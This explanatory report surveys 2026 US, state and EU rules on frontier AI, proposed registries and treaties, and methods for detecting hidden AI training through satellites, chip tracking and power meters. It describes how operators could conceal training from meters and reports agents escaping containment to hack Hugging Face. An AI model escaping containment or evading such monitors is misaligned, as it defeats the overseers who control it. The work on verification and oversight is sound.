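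The commitment had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have convened the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five steps is to report to the government.

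The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. But Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump continues to oppose legislation.

### Military and national security work

The three states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to assess or report the danger from, for example, the Defense Department's lawful use of its model. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or a company acting on its own behalf.

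SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore override a duty to report, although the law does not specify how direct the conflict must be. The laws of New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so they cover private contractors but not government laboratories. New York also exempts its accredited universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI.

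The EU's exemption is broader. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is responsible. A private arms start-up that builds targeting software only for military use is therefore exempt. If it also sold the system for civilian purposes, the Act would apply.

### What would a secretive developer have to disclose?

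A company with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP cannot lawfully hide that it is a frontier developer. From January 2027, if it operates in New York or Illinois, it will have to disclose its identity and main owners there. California requires it to publish a framework and submit summaries of any internal-use assessments. But no state requires it to announce a training run, explain the model's purpose or say where its chips are. Executive Order 14110 previously required it to report its training plans and the location of any very large cluster.

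If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish a release report. It could still break the law by lying about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own framework, but enforcement would depend on someone finding out. How much outsiders can learn about internal use is a separate question.

A start-up could have even less to disclose. Suppose investors gave it several billion dollars and it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before it had significant revenue. It would not count as a large developer, because the threshold that spares small businesses paperwork is based on revenue rather than on what a company can build. It would therefore owe no framework, internal-use summaries or disclosure statement. As long as it kept the model to itself, it would have to report only serious incidents to a state, and it would face no civil penalty under these laws for failing to report one.

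None of the three states requires a report on a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever the developer intends. The EU would require one above 10^25 FLOP, but only if the model reached the EU market. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that models made by smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

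The state laws also exclude nearly everyone who adapts an open-weight model. They count the compute a developer itself uses for training, so a criminal group that downloads a large model and fine-tunes it on a few machines does not become a frontier developer. Any reporting duties stay with the company that originally released the model.

Specialised models also fall outside the laws in all three states, which cover only foundation models. A system trained solely to recognise targets or design proteins would not count, however much compute it used. The 2023 order did cover one type of narrow model, through its 10^23 threshold for biology. The Russian drone team would not have had to file anything in any of the three states. If it had worked in the EU and built its swarm only for military use, the AI Act would not have applied either.

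## What wider systems of tracking have been proposed?

Proposals to extend AI tracking beyond current law range from a confidential list of the largest models to an international agreement that would subject almost every sizeable cluster of AI chips to inspection. Some would only require developers to register their models with the government. Others would require developers to get a licence before training, and the strictest would ban large training runs.

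### National registries

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, turned the idea into a full design.

Under one proposal, a developer would register each new frontier model before releasing it to the public. The threshold for registration would be set above the models of September 2024 but low enough to include the next generation. Each entry would identify the company and describe the model's size, training compute, hardware and functions. It would also give the type and source of the training data, the results of any tests, and whether the weights are open. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

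A developer that failed to register would face a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover. But the main pressure would come from customers. Any business using a frontier model would have to check that the model was registered, so an unregistered one would have few lawful buyers.

McKernon and colleagues point out that registries are common in other industries. Chemical companies in the EU must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American organisations that handle certain dangerous agents must also register, and officials verify their filings through inspections and run background checks on key staff. Without similar checks, a model registry would rely on developers to describe their own work honestly.

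The registry would help most after an attack. If investigators found out which model the attackers had used, they could look up the company behind it, see what the company's tests had shown and know whom to take to court. The registry would do much less about a frontier company that secretly misused its own model, because companies have to register a model only when they release it publicly. Customers who misuse a hosted model and groups that adapt an open-weight one would not have to register anything.

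### Shared reports and early warnings

A developer may discover a dangerous ability at any point in testing, or months after release, when a registry entry is already out of date. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) instead proposes a continuing exchange in which developers document safety-critical information and send it to government bodies and other developers. Officials can use it to write more precise rules, while rival companies test their own models for the same problem and tighten their safeguards if they find it. Independent experts from universities and civil society receive the key facts and advise both groups.

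If a company found today that its new model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, its competitors might not learn of this until their own customers had used their models for such work. Under the proposal, competitors would hear early enough to check their own models. Outside experts would also give officials a second opinion on how serious the finding was, so officials would not have to rely on the company's view.

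The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, proposed a central clearing house for information about dual-use AI capabilities, such as hacking, helping with biological or chemical weapons, or self-copying and spreading. Its proposal, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, would have Congress give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Defenders would hear about a new capability before the public did, giving them as much time as possible to prepare. The system would also share news of AI tools useful for defence.

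The idea resembles a long-standing custom in software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. A model's abilities are harder to fix than a flaw in a program. For example, if a model became much better at breaking into hospital systems, the clearing house could warn the hospitals, but they would still need months to replace old equipment.

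Unlike a registry, an early warning lets defenders act without knowing who the attacker is. Hospitals that had strengthened their systems would be safer both from a customer misusing a hosted model and from a criminal group running an open-weight one. However, the warnings depend on developers' reports, and a company that intended to use a dangerous capability itself would have a strong reason not to report it. Congress could make reporting mandatory. A House bill from June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

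### The FRONTIER Act

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same trigger as in the state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers of any size 72 hours to report a serious incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Members of the public could also submit reports, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. The act would address two gaps in California's law. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, and a small frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day it hid an incident.

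Registration would begin at the next tier, for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. These companies would have to file a statement of who owns them before developing or running a frontier model. They would also have to hire an auditor every year and send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Unlike a licensing authority, the Under Secretary would have no general power to refuse a company that had filed properly and paid its fee. As under the state laws, a well-funded start-up with almost no revenue could stay below this tier, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests.

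The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company of that size would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifiers would have access to staff, computer systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as released products. At least every six months, they would send their findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before officials saw it. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

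The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

Of the four routes to a weapon, the bill would do most to address the misuse of an unreleased model by a frontier company or a faction inside one. Verifiers would read the records needed to find a hidden project, although their job would be to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Unlike California's law, the bill also counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk. Like the state laws, it leaves out conventional rockets and, probably, criminal groups that fine-tune a downloaded model.

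Two other provisions could reduce what governments know. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

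### Other plans in Washington

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53 as too weak, published its own plan in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government set binding safety standards and require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. The reports would explain how people oversee the automated work and use figures that an auditor could check. Developers would have four business days to report a material change.

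The focus on automated research is somewhat relevant to secret weapons work, because a company that automates its research has fewer employees who could report such work. Quarterly figures would show officials which companies had automated enough for a handful of employees to run a hidden project, though they would not reveal the project itself.

In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation advised the administration to choose developers for review instead of regulating models one at a time, because a current system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the compute available to run it. A company could make an old model much more capable without training a new one, and a rule that covered only training runs would miss the change.

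Senators have been working on separate proposals. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* in mid-September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Ten days later, Gold (2026) described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

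A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. They announced it in September, after more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. It has not become law.

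*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. It defines banned systems by ability rather than compute, covering any that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

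The definition is broad enough that a prosecutor might argue it already applies to some models in use, since a system only has to match people to qualify. It would also cover a frontier company whose leaders wanted to use AI to seize power, but a drone that can only recognise and attack a vehicle would be legal under the bill. Officials cannot judge a model's abilities unless they know it exists and can test it, so the pause would be easier to enforce against well-known companies than against a developer nobody was watching.

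### An international limit on training

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and officials would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

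The largest known training run used about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have been illegal too. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they expect better methods to make models of a given size more capable over time.

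To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Owners would have to put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and medium-sized businesses as well as the big AI companies.

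Inspectors would then check whether a cluster of chips was training a new model or running an existing one, which at first would require continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the visits. For approved training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer was using only permitted methods.

The draft agreement would also prohibit research into more efficient general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which the agreement requires any monitoring. The team would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to detect prohibited research. They think this is feasible because only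 thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

Countries that broke the rules, or refused to join while building advanced AI, would face diplomatic pressure, export controls and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take further steps to disrupt their AI development. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign such an agreement and suggest starting with transparency measures, then adding the restrictions in stages.

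Governments could also adopt the tracking globally without the ban. Every owner of a large cluster would register its chips and keep a receipt for each big job, showing when it ran and how much compute it used. Inspectors would visit a sample of sites, compare the receipts with the machines, and ask further questions if a chip was missing or the records had an unexplained gap. Owners could still train whatever they liked, so this regime would restrict them less than MIRI's, and officials would have less reason to ask what a model was for. It is a technical question whether anyone could produce receipts that are hard to forge.

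### A start-up with 64 chips

Suppose a start-up owns 64 H100 chips and uses them to train a guidance model for attack drones, while telling outsiders that the drones will inspect crops. The training uses 10^23 FLOP and would take about 45 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The chips would have cost around $2 million at the price Scher and colleagues give.

| Proposal | Trigger | Route it mainly touches | What officials would learn about the start-up |
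|---|---|---|---|
| **National registry** | Public release of a model above the 2024 frontier | Released models, hosted or open-weight | Nothing |
| **Shared reports and clearing house** | A developer finds a dangerous capability | Misuse of hosted and open-weight models, by warning defenders | Nothing, unless it reported itself |
| **FRONTIER Act** | 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | A frontier developer's own model | Nothing |
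| **Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan** | Being a frontier developer | A frontier developer's own model | Nothing |
| **Sanders and Casar bill** | Broad human-level ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | A frontier developer's own model | Nothing about a narrow model |
| **Global compute regime** | Ownership of a large cluster | Any route that needs many chips | Where the chips are, and the date and size of the run |
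| **MIRI's draft agreement** | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or 10^22 FLOP | Any route that needs many chips or much training | The same, plus its training methods, before it began |

The American proposals would miss the start-up by a wide margin. Its chips would need about 124 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would know the start-up's name, see its equipment and be able to refuse the training run before it started. They might well approve it anyway, because the agreement is meant to stop general AI from becoming superintelligent and allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors looking for new general-purpose algorithms would find none in a model that steers a small aircraft.

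The 16-chip limit also leaves a gap, because a cluster of that size needs no monitoring and could complete the same 10^23 FLOP run in about six months. The start-up would break the rules by training without approval, but no inspector would be on site to notice. A delay of a few months may not matter much to a drone company with other engineering to do.

### Building the system early

Supporters of wider tracking give several reasons not to wait. McKernon and colleagues argue that governments can't write good rules for an industry they can't see, and that later rules depend on the list of names a registry provides. A registry would mostly collect information that developers already have, so it would cost little to start. Scher and colleagues argue more urgently that every year governments delay, manufacturers ship more chips to more places, and finding them all becomes harder. Once a dangerous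 model exists, officials would also have to control who runs it, which means watching far more computers than they would to prevent its training.

Recent incidents have strengthened the case against leaving oversight to companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and partners including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. They also ask Congress not to override stronger state laws, which both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would do.

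The main objection to using these systems to find secret weapons is that they all measure capability. Operations, chips, revenue and test scores do not show whether someone intends an attack. Strict tracking would place thousands of harmless research groups under supervision but would miss a cartel's workshop that needs only a few circuit boards. Even MIRI's draft, which has by far the lowest thresholds, treats preventing misuse as a secondary benefit of a halt proposed for other reasons.

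Supporters can reply that knowing who has the capability still helps investigators decide where to look. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and an official who knows which ones they are can question their staff and read their audits. This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, where the organisations are few and the potential damage is large. The argument weakens as the threshold falls, because each reduction adds many more innocent chip owners than weapon builders. At 16 chips, inspectors would need some other reason to suspect one start-up among all the laboratories, hospitals and game studios with similar equipment.

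Early action also can't recover the many open-weight models that people have already downloaded and can run on consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A new registry or a limit on future training would not show officials who has copies of these models or what they are doing with them.

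## Can a hidden data centre or training run be detected?

Detecting secret AI work involves two tasks. The first is finding an undeclared data centre, using photographs, permits, electricity data and trade records. The second is checking what the chips in a known data centre are doing, which takes instruments on the site or the operator's own records. Only the second task matters for a frontier company, because its buildings are well known, but if a small group were working in a rented warehouse, inspectors would have to find the warehouse first.

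### Finding large sites from above

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centres shows how much outsiders can find. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the map covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It includes 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. In September, it had 86 sites and covered 44% of compute, so adding 13 sites raised coverage by only two percentage points, probably because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months.

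The other 54% isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and has not yet studied many of the others.

Its researchers usually start from a news story or a company statement. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

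Analysts can also use the images to estimate roughly how much computing a site can do. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much power the chips can draw, and from that analysts can estimate how many chips there are. Where Epoch AI could compare its power estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. The first estimate for one Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

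Coverage is weak below about 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI accepts that many smaller sites could together hold significant compute. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 100-megawatt site could hold 50,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. A site near the limit of what outsiders reliably notice could therefore train a model large enough to fall under California's law.

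Satellite images would not help detect the hypothetical drone start-up's 64 chips, which would draw only about 130 kilowatts and fit in one room.

Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site even when it knows the site's size, because AI companies rent much of their compute, often under secret arrangements. The federal government and private analysts face the same limit. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that one of these analysts, SemiAnalysis, sells companies its own satellite-based model of the industry.

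In their working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), mainly researchers at the think tank RAND, treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger checks. They expect that a determined state could evade satellite detection, but add that hiding a large site would cost extra and involve more people, any of whom might talk. A private company would find it harder than a state to pay those costs and keep its contractors quiet.

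### Permits and electricity

American data centres usually need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. Permit applications list the number and size of the generators and may include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI finds many of these applications in local governments' online databases, sometimes before construction starts. Other countries, and some American counties, publish much less.

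Grid data can also give early warning. A large site needs its own substation, and the local grid operator has to plan for the demand. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, announced a series of large new customers, many of them data centres. These records are useful for sites that draw tens or hundreds of megawatts, but the start-up, at 130 kilowatts, would look like any other small business.

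Regulators could combine all this into a map of known computing clusters and their owners, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Company announcements, compulsory reports and chip sellers' records would supply most entries, and satellite images and energy tracking could reveal undeclared clusters. Because such unilateral monitoring is intrusive, the researchers think it may suit only high-risk actors suspected of persistent false reporting.

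Executive Order 14110 briefly required reports on clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, and these reports could have supplied part of such a map. A cluster at that threshold has about 100,000 H100s, twice as many as in the 100-megawatt example.

### Following the chips

Sales records are another way to find out who has AI chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world had chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The estimate is based on financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A 1% error would amount to 150,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under three weeks.

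Smuggling shows how many chips can go untracked. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and would be roughly a third of all AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inference about undocumented cases.

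Investigators have looked for evidence of chip smuggling in online advertisements and trade records. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

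Records can occasionally reveal very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. That is close to the start-up's 64 chips. C4ADS also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. But it was looking for breaches of export rules, partly in Chinese government records. If the start-up bought its chips lawfully at home, it would not break any export rules and might not appear in any public record.

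The smuggling estimates don't measure weapons work either, since most of the buyers may simply want to build ordinary AI products.

### Checking where a chip is

If chips could report their location, regulators would have less need to work out where they had gone. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not reached forbidden destinations. Owners' declarations, inspections and location signals could all qualify. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

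A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ordinary networks are slower than light, so the real distance is shorter. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method can more easily show that a chip is in the wrong country than identify the building it is in.

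The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, which could give an owner time to prepare.

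In early December the House included the act in its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The committee's text covers chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it would not track chips that an American company bought and used at home. The tracking also would not reveal what a chip was calculating.

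### Comparing a developer's own figures

Once regulators know about a site, the easiest check is to compare estimates of the compute used to train a model. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. The second uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A developer that supplied both figures would have to make them agree, and a regulator could add a third estimate based on electricity use.

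Honest estimates of a model's training compute can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten as evidence of a breach. Between those figures, a discrepancy near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could be either an honest difference or a breach. Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Neither method would catch a developer that invented a consistent set of figures. Both also require the regulator to know that the model exists, and someone training a weapon in secret would not declare it.

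### Why training has a rhythm

Power meters could provide evidence of a training run that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. To train a large model, thousands of chips work on separate pieces of data, then stop to share their results before starting the next round. They draw about 30% less power while sharing than while calculating. All the chips follow this cycle together, roughly once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with it.

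By contrast, when a data centre serves a finished model to customers, its power use fluctuates without a regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps changing which ones it processes together.

The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts, because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others and lengthens the cycle for a while. A simple test for a fixed frequency therefore fails quickly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their detector divides a recording into short overlapping pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency drifts only slowly from one piece to the next. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or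 less, so an electricity bill would not reveal the signal.

The October study tested whether the detector could distinguish a site that was serving customers, as its operator had declared, from one that was secretly training a large model. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It still caught every run that used only a fifth of the site's AI power.

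A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. At that rate, one run at each of 1,000 innocent sites would produce about one false alarm on average.

They then tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. The strongest concealment they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the running test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and at least 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the test continued.

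In experiments with a small language model, concealment also increased the compute needed to train it equally well by between 93% and 267%. The strongest concealment needed the least extra compute, 93%, which would turn a 100-day run into one of 193 days on the same chips. Nearly doubling the training time would seriously handicap a company racing its competitors, but it would matter less to a group whose run normally takes a week. Nobody has measured how much extra compute concealment would require for a frontier model.

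All the power data came from a simulation. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but data-centre companies don't publish readings from whole sites. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of customer traffic themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real traffic is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms. Other regular activity can trigger it too, including some scientific programs, bulk processing with a finished model and a chip's power management. An alarm would be a reason to question the operator, but it wouldn't prove that anyone was training a model.

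### How much work a meter can rule out

Inspectors may also want to know how much computing took place, since most laws and proposals set their thresholds by that amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, November 2026) found that inspectors can't calculate this by dividing the total energy used by the energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies too much. On one type of chip, Nvidia's A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the calculation.

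The energy used over any period has three parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use. Inspectors know how much work the operator declared, but they have to accept any total that an honest operator could have produced doing that work. If the declared work used less energy than the maximum they must accept, the difference could have powered undeclared work.

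Even if inspectors have confirmed what type of arithmetic the declared work used, each operation can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, which leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained. The hidden operation that needed the least energy in the study used 0.51 picojoules, so in the worst case each declared operation could provide cover for about two hidden ones. The machine's speed also limits hidden work, which has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free.

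Kimpson and colleagues combine the two limits in a single number, beta (β). It is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at full capacity in the same period:

β = largest hidden work the reading can't exclude ÷ full capacity

Suppose a site could perform 10^26 operations in the period. That would take about 10,000 H100s running at their peak speed for nearly four months. The study's three main values of beta would leave this much room:

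| Beta | Where the value comes from | Room for hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| **1.16** | Upper limit with a trusted meter, if inspectors have confirmed the declared work | 1.16 × 10^26 operations |
| **0.41** | Hidden work that the researchers actually ran without exceeding the energy allowed for honest work | 4.1 × 10^25 operations |
| **0.059** | Upper limit if several further conditions all hold | 5.9 × 10^24 operations |

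Beta can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in operations of the declared type, and a chip can do some simpler types of operation faster. For a meter used this way, the true maximum of beta is between 0.41 and 1.16. The site could hide a run four times the EU threshold if the maximum is 0.41, and one above the American threshold of 10^26 operations if it is 1.16.

The lowest value of beta, 0.059, depends on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. They would have to rerun the declared work on their own hardware, observe the speed and memory use of the operator's chips, and know that any hidden work resembled one of two measured examples. They would also have to rule out some idle states of the chip. No deployable method exists for observing the chips' speed independently, and without that observation, rerunning the work leaves beta at about 1. Even at 0.059, the site would have enough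 spare compute to train the start-up's 10^23 FLOP drone model 59 times.

These figures come from individual A100 chips in a laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole site, so the example simply scales up their result. They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip. A meter on a building's power supply would include cooling and other equipment, making its reading more ambiguous.

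### Why the two studies agree

The October study found that a meter can detect most hidden training, but the November study found that it is poor at ruling out hidden work. Both can be true because they rely on different information from the meter. The detector uses the pattern of energy use over time, which indicates what kind of work is running. Beta depends only on total energy, a rough guide to the amount of work. A strong pattern can therefore show that a site is training a model without showing how large the model is.

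The detector is therefore most useful where the operator has promised not to train at all. A frontier developer trains models constantly, so inspectors would expect to see a beat at its data centres. They would need to know whether some of that training was undeclared, which the meter measures poorly.

Small jobs are even harder to detect. In the simulation, every site ran four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, each using about 1.25% of the AI workload's peak power. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that jobs of this size would not trigger it. Fine-tuning an existing model for a weapon might need no more power than that. An employee who used a finished model to attack another company's network would add to the ordinary irregular traffic, without the regular pattern that training produces.

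### Six layers of checks

Because each method has gaps, Baker (a co-author of both power studies) and colleagues propose combining six of them. Their design is meant to help governments check each other's compliance with an agreement, and it covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Operators would declare their clusters and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were true, that known clusters ran nothing else, and that no large cluster was left undeclared.

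| Layer | What inspectors would get | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic features exist, but are probably not secure enough | Flaws in the hardware are hard to repair |
| **Network taps** | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Weaker versions see only part of the traffic |
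| **Power meters and other sensors** | A check on whether declared work explains the total | Needs sensors, secure computers and better methods | Imprecise |
| **Whistleblower schemes** | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| **Staff interviews** | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| **National intelligence** | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check it |

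Each layer is meant to work largely on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers can also protect each other. For example, tampering with a chip or a meter takes skilled people, any of whom might become an informant.

Inspectors could test a declaration by choosing random segments of a training run, repeating them on computers that both sides trust, and comparing the results. This would show whether the declared work took place, which the November study assumes. Inspectors could also test the declared model, for instance to see whether it gives useful help with biological weapons. Of the methods in this section, these tests come closest to examining what a model could do as a weapon.

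Baker and colleagues conclude that a government could eventually trust such a system, but that the three technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. They think outside sensors are best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. This is a serious limitation for detecting secret weapons work, because even a small share of a frontier data centre is a lot of compute. Precise measurement might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of them.

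### Checks built into chips

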